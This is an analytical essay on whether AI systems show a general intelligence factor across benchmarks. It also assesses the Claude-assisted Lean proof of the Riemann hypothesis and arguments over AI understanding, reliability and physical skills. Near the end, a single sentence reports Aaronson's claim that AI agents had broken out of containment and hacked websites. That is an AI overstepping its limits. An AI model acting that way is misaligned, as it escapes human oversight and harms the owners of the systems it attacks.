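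Factor analysis in the strict sense leaves out whatever is specific to a single test, including luck on the day, and would give 70% here. Researchers have used both methods on AI, so the percentages they report are not exactly comparable.

A large first component does not prove that a single ability produces it, an objection Godfrey Thomson raised to Spearman in 1916. For example, if there were a thousand tiny, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a random 700 of them, any two tests would share about 490, or 70% of what each one uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.7. Ten such tests would have the same 73% first component as before, even though there would be no general ability. Later psychologists suggested that abilities help each other develop, as reading helps vocabulary, which would also make scores rise together.

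In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern, which he calls psychometric g, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it. Few researchers doubt the pattern. He notes that g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95 and predict how people do at school and at work. But psychologists still disagree about what causes the pattern.

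Researchers have also reported general factors in orangutans, dogs, deer and mice, which makes it less likely that g is just a product of schooling or written exams. But these studies each compare members of a single species, so they can't show whether a parrot is smarter than an octopus, the kind of ranking Kelly objected to.

### Correlations among language models

Language models show these correlations, unlike the programs Pinker had in mind when he called g irrelevant to AI. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, where developers share their work, and removed near-copies, which left 591. They compared the models' scores on 12 tests, including school mathematics, everyday reasoning, medicine, law and passages about history. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, which is more than in people.

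Part of that difference comes from the choice of tests. Half of the AI tests had 300 questions or more, and scores on long tests depend less on luck, which raises the correlations between them. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. All 12 tests were also verbal or mathematical, and similar tests correlate more strongly. But even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the models' abilities do seem more strongly correlated than people's.

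Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, like those that psychologists find in people. They found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. They also declined to call the general factor "intelligence". A model might do well because its training covered similar material, in which case "achievement" would be a better word. This is Chollet's distinction between skill and learning efficiency. The correlations can't show which of the two the general factor reflects, because training on similar material could raise all 12 scores as easily as efficient learning could.

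Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got nearly the same result from different tests. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.73. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed category. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. This small gap is more informative than the overall figure, because it should be much larger if coding and mathematics were separate talents. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, so the evidence for those pairs is thin.

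Some tests do not fit the pattern of scores rising together. Krakauer found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and MMLU-Pro, a hard exam of general knowledge, though few models had taken both. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as an intelligence test. The models that did best on the puzzles were often not the ones that users preferred, or the ones that did best at practical tasks such as answering programming questions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs, and stop assuming that "intelligence" explains its performance. The correlations can still be useful to someone who accepts this advice, because they show which scores rise together without relying on a theory of intelligence.

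Epoch AI also examined what the common dimension leaves unexplained. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component, which is the common dimension, captures about half of the variance in scores. This is lower than a typical correlation of 0.73 would suggest, but the analysis used a different set of benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores. A second, much smaller component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title.

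The likely reason is that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. The analyst observed that Anthropic's models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra investment in it. About a year later, as Mowshowitz describes, Claude and an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis. A fixed weakness of AI systems would be harder to remove so quickly, so this second dimension seems more to reflect what one company had chosen to work on.

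### One index for all models

The strength of the first dimension encouraged Epoch to give every model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. Epoch therefore borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original version. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

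expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together, using only the scores, and then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so although a ten-point difference has a meaning, a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

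ARC-AGI and a machine-learning test called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes, which measure how sharply scores rise with ability, are 0.21 and 0.08. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models very well when their ability is near its difficulty, but barely separates models far above or below it.

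Scores have risen fast. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani (2026) reported. In November, Epoch's newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The formula predicts that a model with that score will get 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI. Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 152, ranked second among 148 models when Anthropic released it in November 2025. It has since dropped to 61st of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page.

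The index is a reasonable summary of how AI systems compare with each other. Its formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index is not independent evidence that one dimension is enough. The relevant evidence is how well the formula fits, and Epoch reports that the predicted scores closely match the real ones.

### Adding people to the scale

The single scale works much worse when it includes people too. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) added nine groups of people to Epoch's framework, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, skilled people without the relevant training got 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models do poorly on ARC-AGI and well on GPQA Diamond. If both tests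 measure the same thing, a single score for each person and model can't place a person above a model on the first test and below it on the second.

To address this, the lab gave each person or model four abilities and weighted them differently for each benchmark. It named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. This version was much better than a single-ability version at predicting scores the lab had held back. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on the scientific tests, about level with a skilled generalist at long computer tasks, and probably above average people but below experts on the abstract puzzles.

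These placements are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, so the lab had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The conclusion that there is more than one dimension is better supported, because it follows from the reversed rankings themselves.

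The gap on puzzles has also narrowed since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by exploring them. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. If AI passes people on the tests where people used to lead, a single scale will fit both better, at least for tests on a screen, because AI will be ahead of people across those tests. The better fit would not show that the two kinds of mind had become alike.

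### Is the common factor shrinking?

Krakauer thinks AI is moving away from a single general ability. He collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and divided the models by release date. He calculated the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming exercises.

| Release dates | Models | First component's share |
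|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He links the fall to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In his account, companies used to improve their models mainly by making them bigger, which helped with everything. Reasoning models gained most on problems that need a long search, such as competition mathematics, and less on tests of recall.

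This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. With only four models, four unrelated benchmarks would typically produce a first component of about 60% by chance, so the 64% in the last row is very weak evidence about how the abilities of recent models are related. Krakauer warns that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more data, but still only 15 models. Correlations can also weaken when every leading model gets about 95% on a test, because the remaining differences are mostly noise. When Krakauer added the models one at a time and kept the earlier ones in, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

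His second piece of evidence comes from five benchmarks. He subtracted the common component from the scores and checked how the remainders correlated. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads this as specialisation masked by the general factor. But arithmetic nearly guarantees that result. Once the common part is gone, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, so a high one forces the others to be low on average. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. It is more interesting that the remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science tend to rise together, as do those for school arithmetic and programming exercises. This suggests some real specialisation, though it is small compared with the common factor.

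### Eighteen scales instead of one

A more basic weakness of factor analysis is that its results depend on which models the researcher includes. This rarely matters in studies of people, because one large sample of adults is much like another, but AI models change every few months. An earlier study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models, whereas Ilić and Gignac found one.

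Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid the problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026) by rating the questions before they look at any model's answers. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. For example, one classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

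OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Adding new models to the study or harder questions to a benchmark does not change this number.

The models had different strengths. Large models had more knowledge than small ones. Reasoning models, including some fairly small ones, did better at logic and quantities, and also at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. Whether a small reasoning model is smarter than a large model without reasoning training therefore depends on the task, as with the person and Machine A in the earlier example. The differences between generations were much simpler. OpenAI's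 oldest models had very low abilities and its newest, o1, had some of the highest.

The scales also predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, a simple statistical program using only the ratings could tell which was which 84% of the time. The figure was 81% for kinds of task the program had not seen before and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A model's average score is the same for both questions, so using it alone would be no better than guessing. To judge whether an AI can handle a particular job, it therefore helps to look at its profile as well as its overall rank.

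The 18 scales that the researchers wrote don't necessarily correspond to 18 separate abilities in AI. They found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. The demands also overlap, since questions that need a lot of logic tend to need other kinds of thinking too. A general factor and a detailed profile can both be accurate, just as a student's average grade and her separate grades can.

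According to Krakauer, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they base their measurements on the leading psychological theory of human abilities. They score an AI on ten broad domains from that theory. This can reveal a weakness even if no popular benchmark covers it. But any total score depends on how the domains are weighted. If the ten domains count equally, a system with full marks in nine and nothing in the tenth gets 90%, even if most jobs require the missing ability. The domains also come from studies of how people differ from each other, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that some of the human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, are very informative about machines.

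### What else could make the scores move together

Scores on different benchmarks could correlate partly because newer models do better on most tests. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren for a similar reason, since older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch warns that one of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and that models so far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test. To check for this effect, Krakauer took 19 models and five benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore explains some of the common factor, but apparently not most of it. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because a straight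 line is a crude description of progress.

Model size is another possible explanation. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in language models is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In his statistical model, size affects several abilities, which then affect scores, with some error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach that extracts abilities from the scores alone. But Ilić and Gignac found that size accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in their general factor, so something else explained most of the variance in their sample. Training methods and data quality are obvious possibilities.

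If Kearns is right, the abilities still rise together because they share a common cause, the model's size. Spearman supposed that g was a common cause too, but engineers can see and control size. This would be reason enough to expect the next, larger model to be better at most things.

Developers also train their models on much the same text from the internet, and they all know which benchmarks the public will look at. Epoch's "Claudiness" analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

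There are past examples of each. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch's analyst leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because developers spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would hardly need if progress in one field carried over to the rest. He suggests testing models on something truly unusual and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

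In the deep world, a model that becomes much better at mathematics should also improve at tasks nobody trained it for. In the contingent world, AI could still become better than people at nearly everything, but companies would have to pay for each improvement, and progress would slow wherever money or training data ran out.

### Robots and other untested tasks

All the benchmarks behind these correlations can be run on a computer. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability. Zhou and colleagues used only text, and few of their questions required much spatial reasoning. Epoch's collection is broader and includes video and computer-aided design, but all its tasks are still done on a computer. Programmers can give a thousand models the same exam in an afternoon, whereas a test of folding laundry needs robots and someone to reset the room. A general factor found in such benchmarks is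 therefore general only across the kinds of task tested.

Correlations across AI systems describe how those systems differ from one another, so even a strong correlation with a physical task would not show how AI compares with people on any task. Suppose three AI models score 60, 75 and 90 at proving theorems and 5, 10 and 15 at folding laundry. The correlation is a perfect 1, and the first component accounts for all of the variance, but a person who scores 90 at folding laundry is still far ahead of all three models.

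Exam results give some reason to expect progress in household robots. Better general models should help if these robots need planning, vision and common sense, and if those abilities improve along with everything else. But a robot also needs good hands, fast reactions and data about touch, which internet text does not supply. Exam results don't show how much each of these matters. A developer could learn more by testing an older and a newer model in the same robot on the same basket of laundry.

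## Are today's AI systems less capable than they seem?

People who say that AI is overestimated can mean at least four things: that the systems do not understand what they produce, that they are unreliable, that they depend on skilled people for guidance, or that they fail outside text and code. Any of these could be true while the others are false, so no single result can settle them all. The most impressive result so far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, is strong evidence that language models can do more than rearrange what they have read. It is weaker evidence that they can work without skilled guidance, and almost no evidence that they are reliable or can do physical tasks such as housework.

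### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. Formally, the hypothesis is that the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some that don't matter. Aaronson gives a version that is easier to picture. Suppose each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, independently of all the others, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis is then that the actual number of primes up to n never differs from this model's prediction by much more than √n. Up to a million, the model predicts about 78,627 primes and there are actually 78,498, a gap of 129, compared with a √n of 1,000. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the ratio of the two counts approaches 1 as n grows, but they could not rule out far bigger gaps among larger numbers.

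AI had made some progress before November. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, told to "Take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis", had failed but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that to 67.2%. By October, Aaronson notes, AI had also proved that no relevant zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, improving on the previous limit of 1/2.

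Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, released the full proof on November 20, but only in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Its 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to the journalist Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

A computer check can go wrong in several ways. The code might prove a theorem that only resembles the Riemann hypothesis, or rely on an extra assumption hidden in its 17 million lines. The checking program might also have a bug, and Aaronson points out that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, spent a day ruling these out. Experts had already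 vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output file, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in it was exactly Mathlib's. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the whole proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

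Andrew Sutherland of MIT looked for hidden assumptions in the proof. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that all 175,187 modules of the code compile without errors. For the proof to be wrong, every program that checked it would need an unnoticed bug that let through the same mistake.

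### How much guidance did Claude need?

Marcus makes the best case that Alpöge deserves much of the credit for the proof. Two days after the announcement, Marcus wrote that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found it on its own. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, worked with Claude for months. Marcus argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process.

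Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, supports part of this. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right place to try them on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives one example that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. The argument uses a chain of operations called theta lifts to study a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, and Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long, or a thousand steps if X is a million. The timeline in his account runs from October 6 to November 16, less than six weeks.

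Alpöge seems to have chosen the direction, while Claude did most of the hardest technical work. A doctoral supervisor and a brilliant student often divide a problem in much the same way, and needing direction doesn't mean the student is bad at mathematics. Marcus is right that the proof doesn't show that AI can choose its own research programme. The proof is evidence that Claude needed guidance, but not that Claude is less capable than it seems.

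The August attempt gives some idea of what Claude could do without Alpöge. Given a one-line instruction, it did not prove the hypothesis, as Marcus would expect, but it improved a bound that specialists had worked on for decades. So it could do original research with very little direction. A cleaner test would be to give only the August instruction to the model that Alpöge used in November.

Expert guidance is also unlikely to explain all the recent results, because there are so many of them. Kai Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". It is hard to believe that someone like Alpöge steered the model through each one. But OpenAI disclosed very little about how it got them. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that nobody outside the company knew the failure rate, the training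 method, or whether the model had produced each proof in one go. He thought the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have no generality at all. His complaint is fair, because 706 successes would be astonishing if the model had tried 1,000 problems but would show that it usually fails if it had tried 100,000.

Marcus also counts tools as help. Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over many years. Human number theorists also depend on other people's theorems, so Claude's reliance on these tools is a poor reason to discount the achievement, but it is a better reason to doubt that the same success will come quickly in fields without a comparable library.

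### Do the systems understand what they produce?

Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", even if its training lasts until the heat death of the universe. Melanie Mitchell, who quotes them in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, bases her own objection on how people learn. People are curious and keep intervening in the world to see what happens. They have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do, whereas a language model starts out by passively predicting the next word. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagrees, arguing that predicting text really well requires understanding the world the text describes.

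Mitchell also warns that a system can be right for the wrong reasons. In 2018, researchers described a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. Its accuracy didn't show that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. It had learned to do this because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training images.

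The Riemann proof is hard to explain away like that. Claude had no published proof to copy, and proof checkers such as Lean reject any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, however plausible it looks. The argument also draws on a remarkable amount of number theory. If understanding means being able to use ideas correctly in a situation that nobody has met before, Claude understands a good deal of number theory. Some people use the word to mean something else, such as conscious insight or a grasp of the physical world, and the proof is not evidence of either.

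De Toffoli and Duede are more worried about whether people understand the proof. They think a proof should be intelligible and shareable, and should give people insight. Mathematicians value proofs partly because each of them can, in principle, check the argument alone instead of taking another person's word for a theorem. They cannot do this with 17 million lines of code, so they have to trust the checking programs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard making the same point: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

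There was no readable paper to help them. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and that Marcus cited that number as a sign that the proof was inelegant. Alpöge later admitted that the figure was a joke, but the real length was still about 60,000 pages. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a rival draft of fewer than 1,000 pages, though he says it is far from finished.

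De Toffoli and Duede have identified a real loss, but it doesn't make Claude worse at finding proofs. A chess player who beats everyone but can't explain a single move is still very good at chess. Their objection does show that Claude is weak at exposition, which is also a mental skill and one that mathematicians prize. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. The first simplifications came much sooner, including a 76,000-line version on November 25 that was less than half a percent of the original length. That much Lean is still unlikely to be pleasant to read, but the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version with his own computer checks.

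### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Another way to find out whether a system is only repeating its training is to give it problems it can't have seen. François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a simple rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy. Language models solved very few of the puzzles for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024, or 88% with far more computation.

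The second test, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. It kept the grids but used puzzles in which several rules interact or a rule changes with the context. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small games without instructions. Players must explore to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The leading models scored below 1% when the test came out. Before the end of the year, GPT-6 Astra reached the 99.9% mentioned earlier.

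Companies prepare their models for famous tests, so some of this improvement may be specific to games of this kind. But a model still has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few observations. Critics most often said language models lacked this ability, and on this evidence the models now have it, at least on a screen.

Failures on puzzles can also mislead. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025 and widely cited by sceptics, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size. They also wrote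 less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had room for more.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied that much of the collapse came from the way Apple had set up the test. The models had to print every move, and the longest solutions did not fit within their output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve a 15-disc tower, several models wrote one. His reply did not explain every failure, since the models also made mistakes on small river crossings that had solutions. But the study was much weaker evidence of an inability to reason than its title suggested, and it tested models now long out of date.

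### Jaggedness and reliability

The word "jagged" describes how AI can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. In her essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell asks how a system can outdo people at advanced mathematics and then fail at an elementary school problem. Her example comes from another Apple study. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis in total, because their size doesn't affect the count. Some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185, and all the models did substantially worse when the researchers added irrelevant details like this.

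Mitchell blames such surprises partly on the way researchers test AI. Benchmarks usually measure how many questions a model answers correctly, but not whether it would still be correct if the questions were slightly reworded. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Sutskever, who is not an AI sceptic, thinks there is a deeper problem: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

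According to Mitchell, people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but the same isn't true of AI. The strong correlations between benchmarks don't necessarily contradict this, because they compare models with one another. A model can be better at arithmetic than every other model and still get a word problem wrong because of an irrelevant detail, such as some kiwis being smaller than average.

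Mathematical results from 2026 provide some direct evidence about AI's reliability. In November, Aaronson observed that nobody had needed to retract any AI result that came with a Lean certificate, which shows that a separate program has checked the proof, but several results without certificates had needed retracting. So AI was still producing wrong proofs that looked good enough to announce, in the same year that it produced some of the best mathematics ever.

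The same model can be far more useful with a checker than without one. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. The probability of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, which is more than 99%. With a checker, the user gets a correct proof almost every time and never sees the failures. Without one, the user has 500 proofs, of which about five are correct, and no quick way to find them.

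Long jobs are harder still, because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. The usual measure of how long a software task AI can complete counts a task as within reach if the system succeeds half the time, which would be too unreliable for work such as bookkeeping. Unreliability is therefore the criticism of AI that has held up best through 2026, although it applies much less to work that a computer can check.

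### What blunders and feats can prove

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we can't conclude from the kiwis that AI isn't really intelligent, or from the Riemann proof that it must be intelligent in general. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by how widely a being can achieve its goals, though they doubt that anyone can reduce it to one score without arbitrary choices. Every finite being, however intelligent, has gaps in what it can do. People can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads or talk to dolphins by echolocation, but these gaps don't strike us as stupid because everyone we know has them.

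AI systems have gaps in different places than people do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", and they expect even the most capable systems to sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. If so, an obvious mistake is not enough to show that a system lacks great general ability. Impressive feats alone don't establish general ability either. Like Pinker, they think a high IQ score is a poor guide to what else a machine can do.

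A single example, whether a great theorem or an absurd mistake, is weak evidence of an AI system's general intelligence. But that doesn't justify dismissing every failure as an oddity. Researchers have to measure how often a system fails, because failing on one reworded question in 10,000 is a quirk, while failing on one in three is a serious limitation. Even a mistake that reveals little about general intelligence can make a system unsuitable for a particular job, as mixing up patients' tablets would in a pharmacy, however good the system was at topology.

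### Work that nobody can check automatically

Marcus's most important doubt is whether the method will work outside mathematics. Formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but difficult almost everywhere else, so he expects Lean and Mathlib to be of little use in biology, business or robotics. He says the proof reminded him of Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. The comparison is unfair to Claude, which can draft letters and write software, as Deep Blue could not. It is much stronger as a warning that the method behind the proof may not generalise.

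Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees with some of this. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". His disagreement with Marcus is mostly about how much that category includes. Yudkowsky includes AI research, because developers can test whether a new model is better than the last one. Marcus thinks of fields like medicine, where testing a treatment can take years and cost a great deal.

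Kai Williams describes a counterintuitive world we might end up in, where AI solves the toughest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Lean, a program that can check mathematical proofs, has no equivalent for weddings. A program can check that the caterer and the band have the same date, but not whether the seating plan will offend the bride's mother. A lot of office work also has some parts that a computer can check and others that depend on taste, trust or knowing the people involved, and the proof doesn't show how well AI does the latter.

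### Robots and cars

LeCun doubts AI's abilities outside text for a different reason. He makes an exception for mathematics and software, where reasoning largely consists of manipulating symbols, which language models do well. The physical world is continuous and messy, and he thinks text contains too little information about it. In talks he often compares the data a child takes in through sight with the text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes per second. That makes about 10^14 bytes, as much as the model's training text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

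The calculation shows that text is not an especially rich source of data, but it doesn't show that vision is necessary for intelligence. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment before, so the useful information is far less than 10^14 bytes. Children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. They can still touch, hear and act on the world, though, and LeCun could reasonably reply that a language model can do none of these during most of its training.

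LeCun's everyday examples are more persuasive. A ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without special training, and a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He asks where the robots are that can do the same. As of December 2026 there is no general household robot, so he is right about housework.

Self-driving cars are a harder case for LeCun. Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and by the company's own figures they have far fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do over the same distance. Machines can therefore handle at least one complicated and dangerous physical task. But Waymo and its predecessor at Google took well over a decade to develop the cars, which rely on laser sensors and detailed maps that a teenager learning to drive doesn't need. They also operate only in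 areas the company has prepared for. This record is consistent with LeCun's claim that machines learn physical skills very inefficiently, but not with a broader claim that AI cannot cope with the physical world.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Some researchers think that people now underestimate AI. In February 2026, nine months before the Riemann proof, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Their main argument was that we call people generally intelligent even though they make mistakes and know nothing about most subjects, so we shouldn't demand perfection or universal expertise from a machine. They also saw no reason to insist that a machine work like a human mind. They thought the best language models met the standard that we apply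 to each other.

Chen's side is right that many definitions of AGI ask for more than any person can do. Demis Hassabis's definition, which includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, would exclude nearly everyone. The argument is less convincing when AI is compared with people on ordinary tasks. An adult who can't prove theorems can still cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no AI can yet do. Chen's side can reply that a person who is paralysed can't do this either and may be brilliant. That is a good reply, and it suggests a fairer test, in which the AI watches through a camera and tells a novice how to cook the meal.

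In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) goes further about his own field. He expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". AI may well have overtaken nearly all of us at proving theorems, but it is less clear that it has overtaken Alpöge, since he was part of the team behind the proof. In keeping with Moravec's paradox, clearing a table is harder for a machine than proving theorems.

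Aaronson is more interested in the habit of changing the test than in the label. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), written two months before the Riemann proof, he says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on when to panic. It would be when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI began solving the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both had happened by September. He recoils from what he calls a "neverending shell game", in which people say after each new feat that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, and then name another that would really change their minds.

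This is a fair criticism of anyone who once said that proving a great theorem would be the test and no longer accepts that test. It is less fair to Marcus, who says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. His position would be hard to defend if an AI did comparably well at a job that no program can check, such as running a small company for a year and ending with satisfied customers and money in the bank.

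## How well have public predictions about AI's abilities held up?

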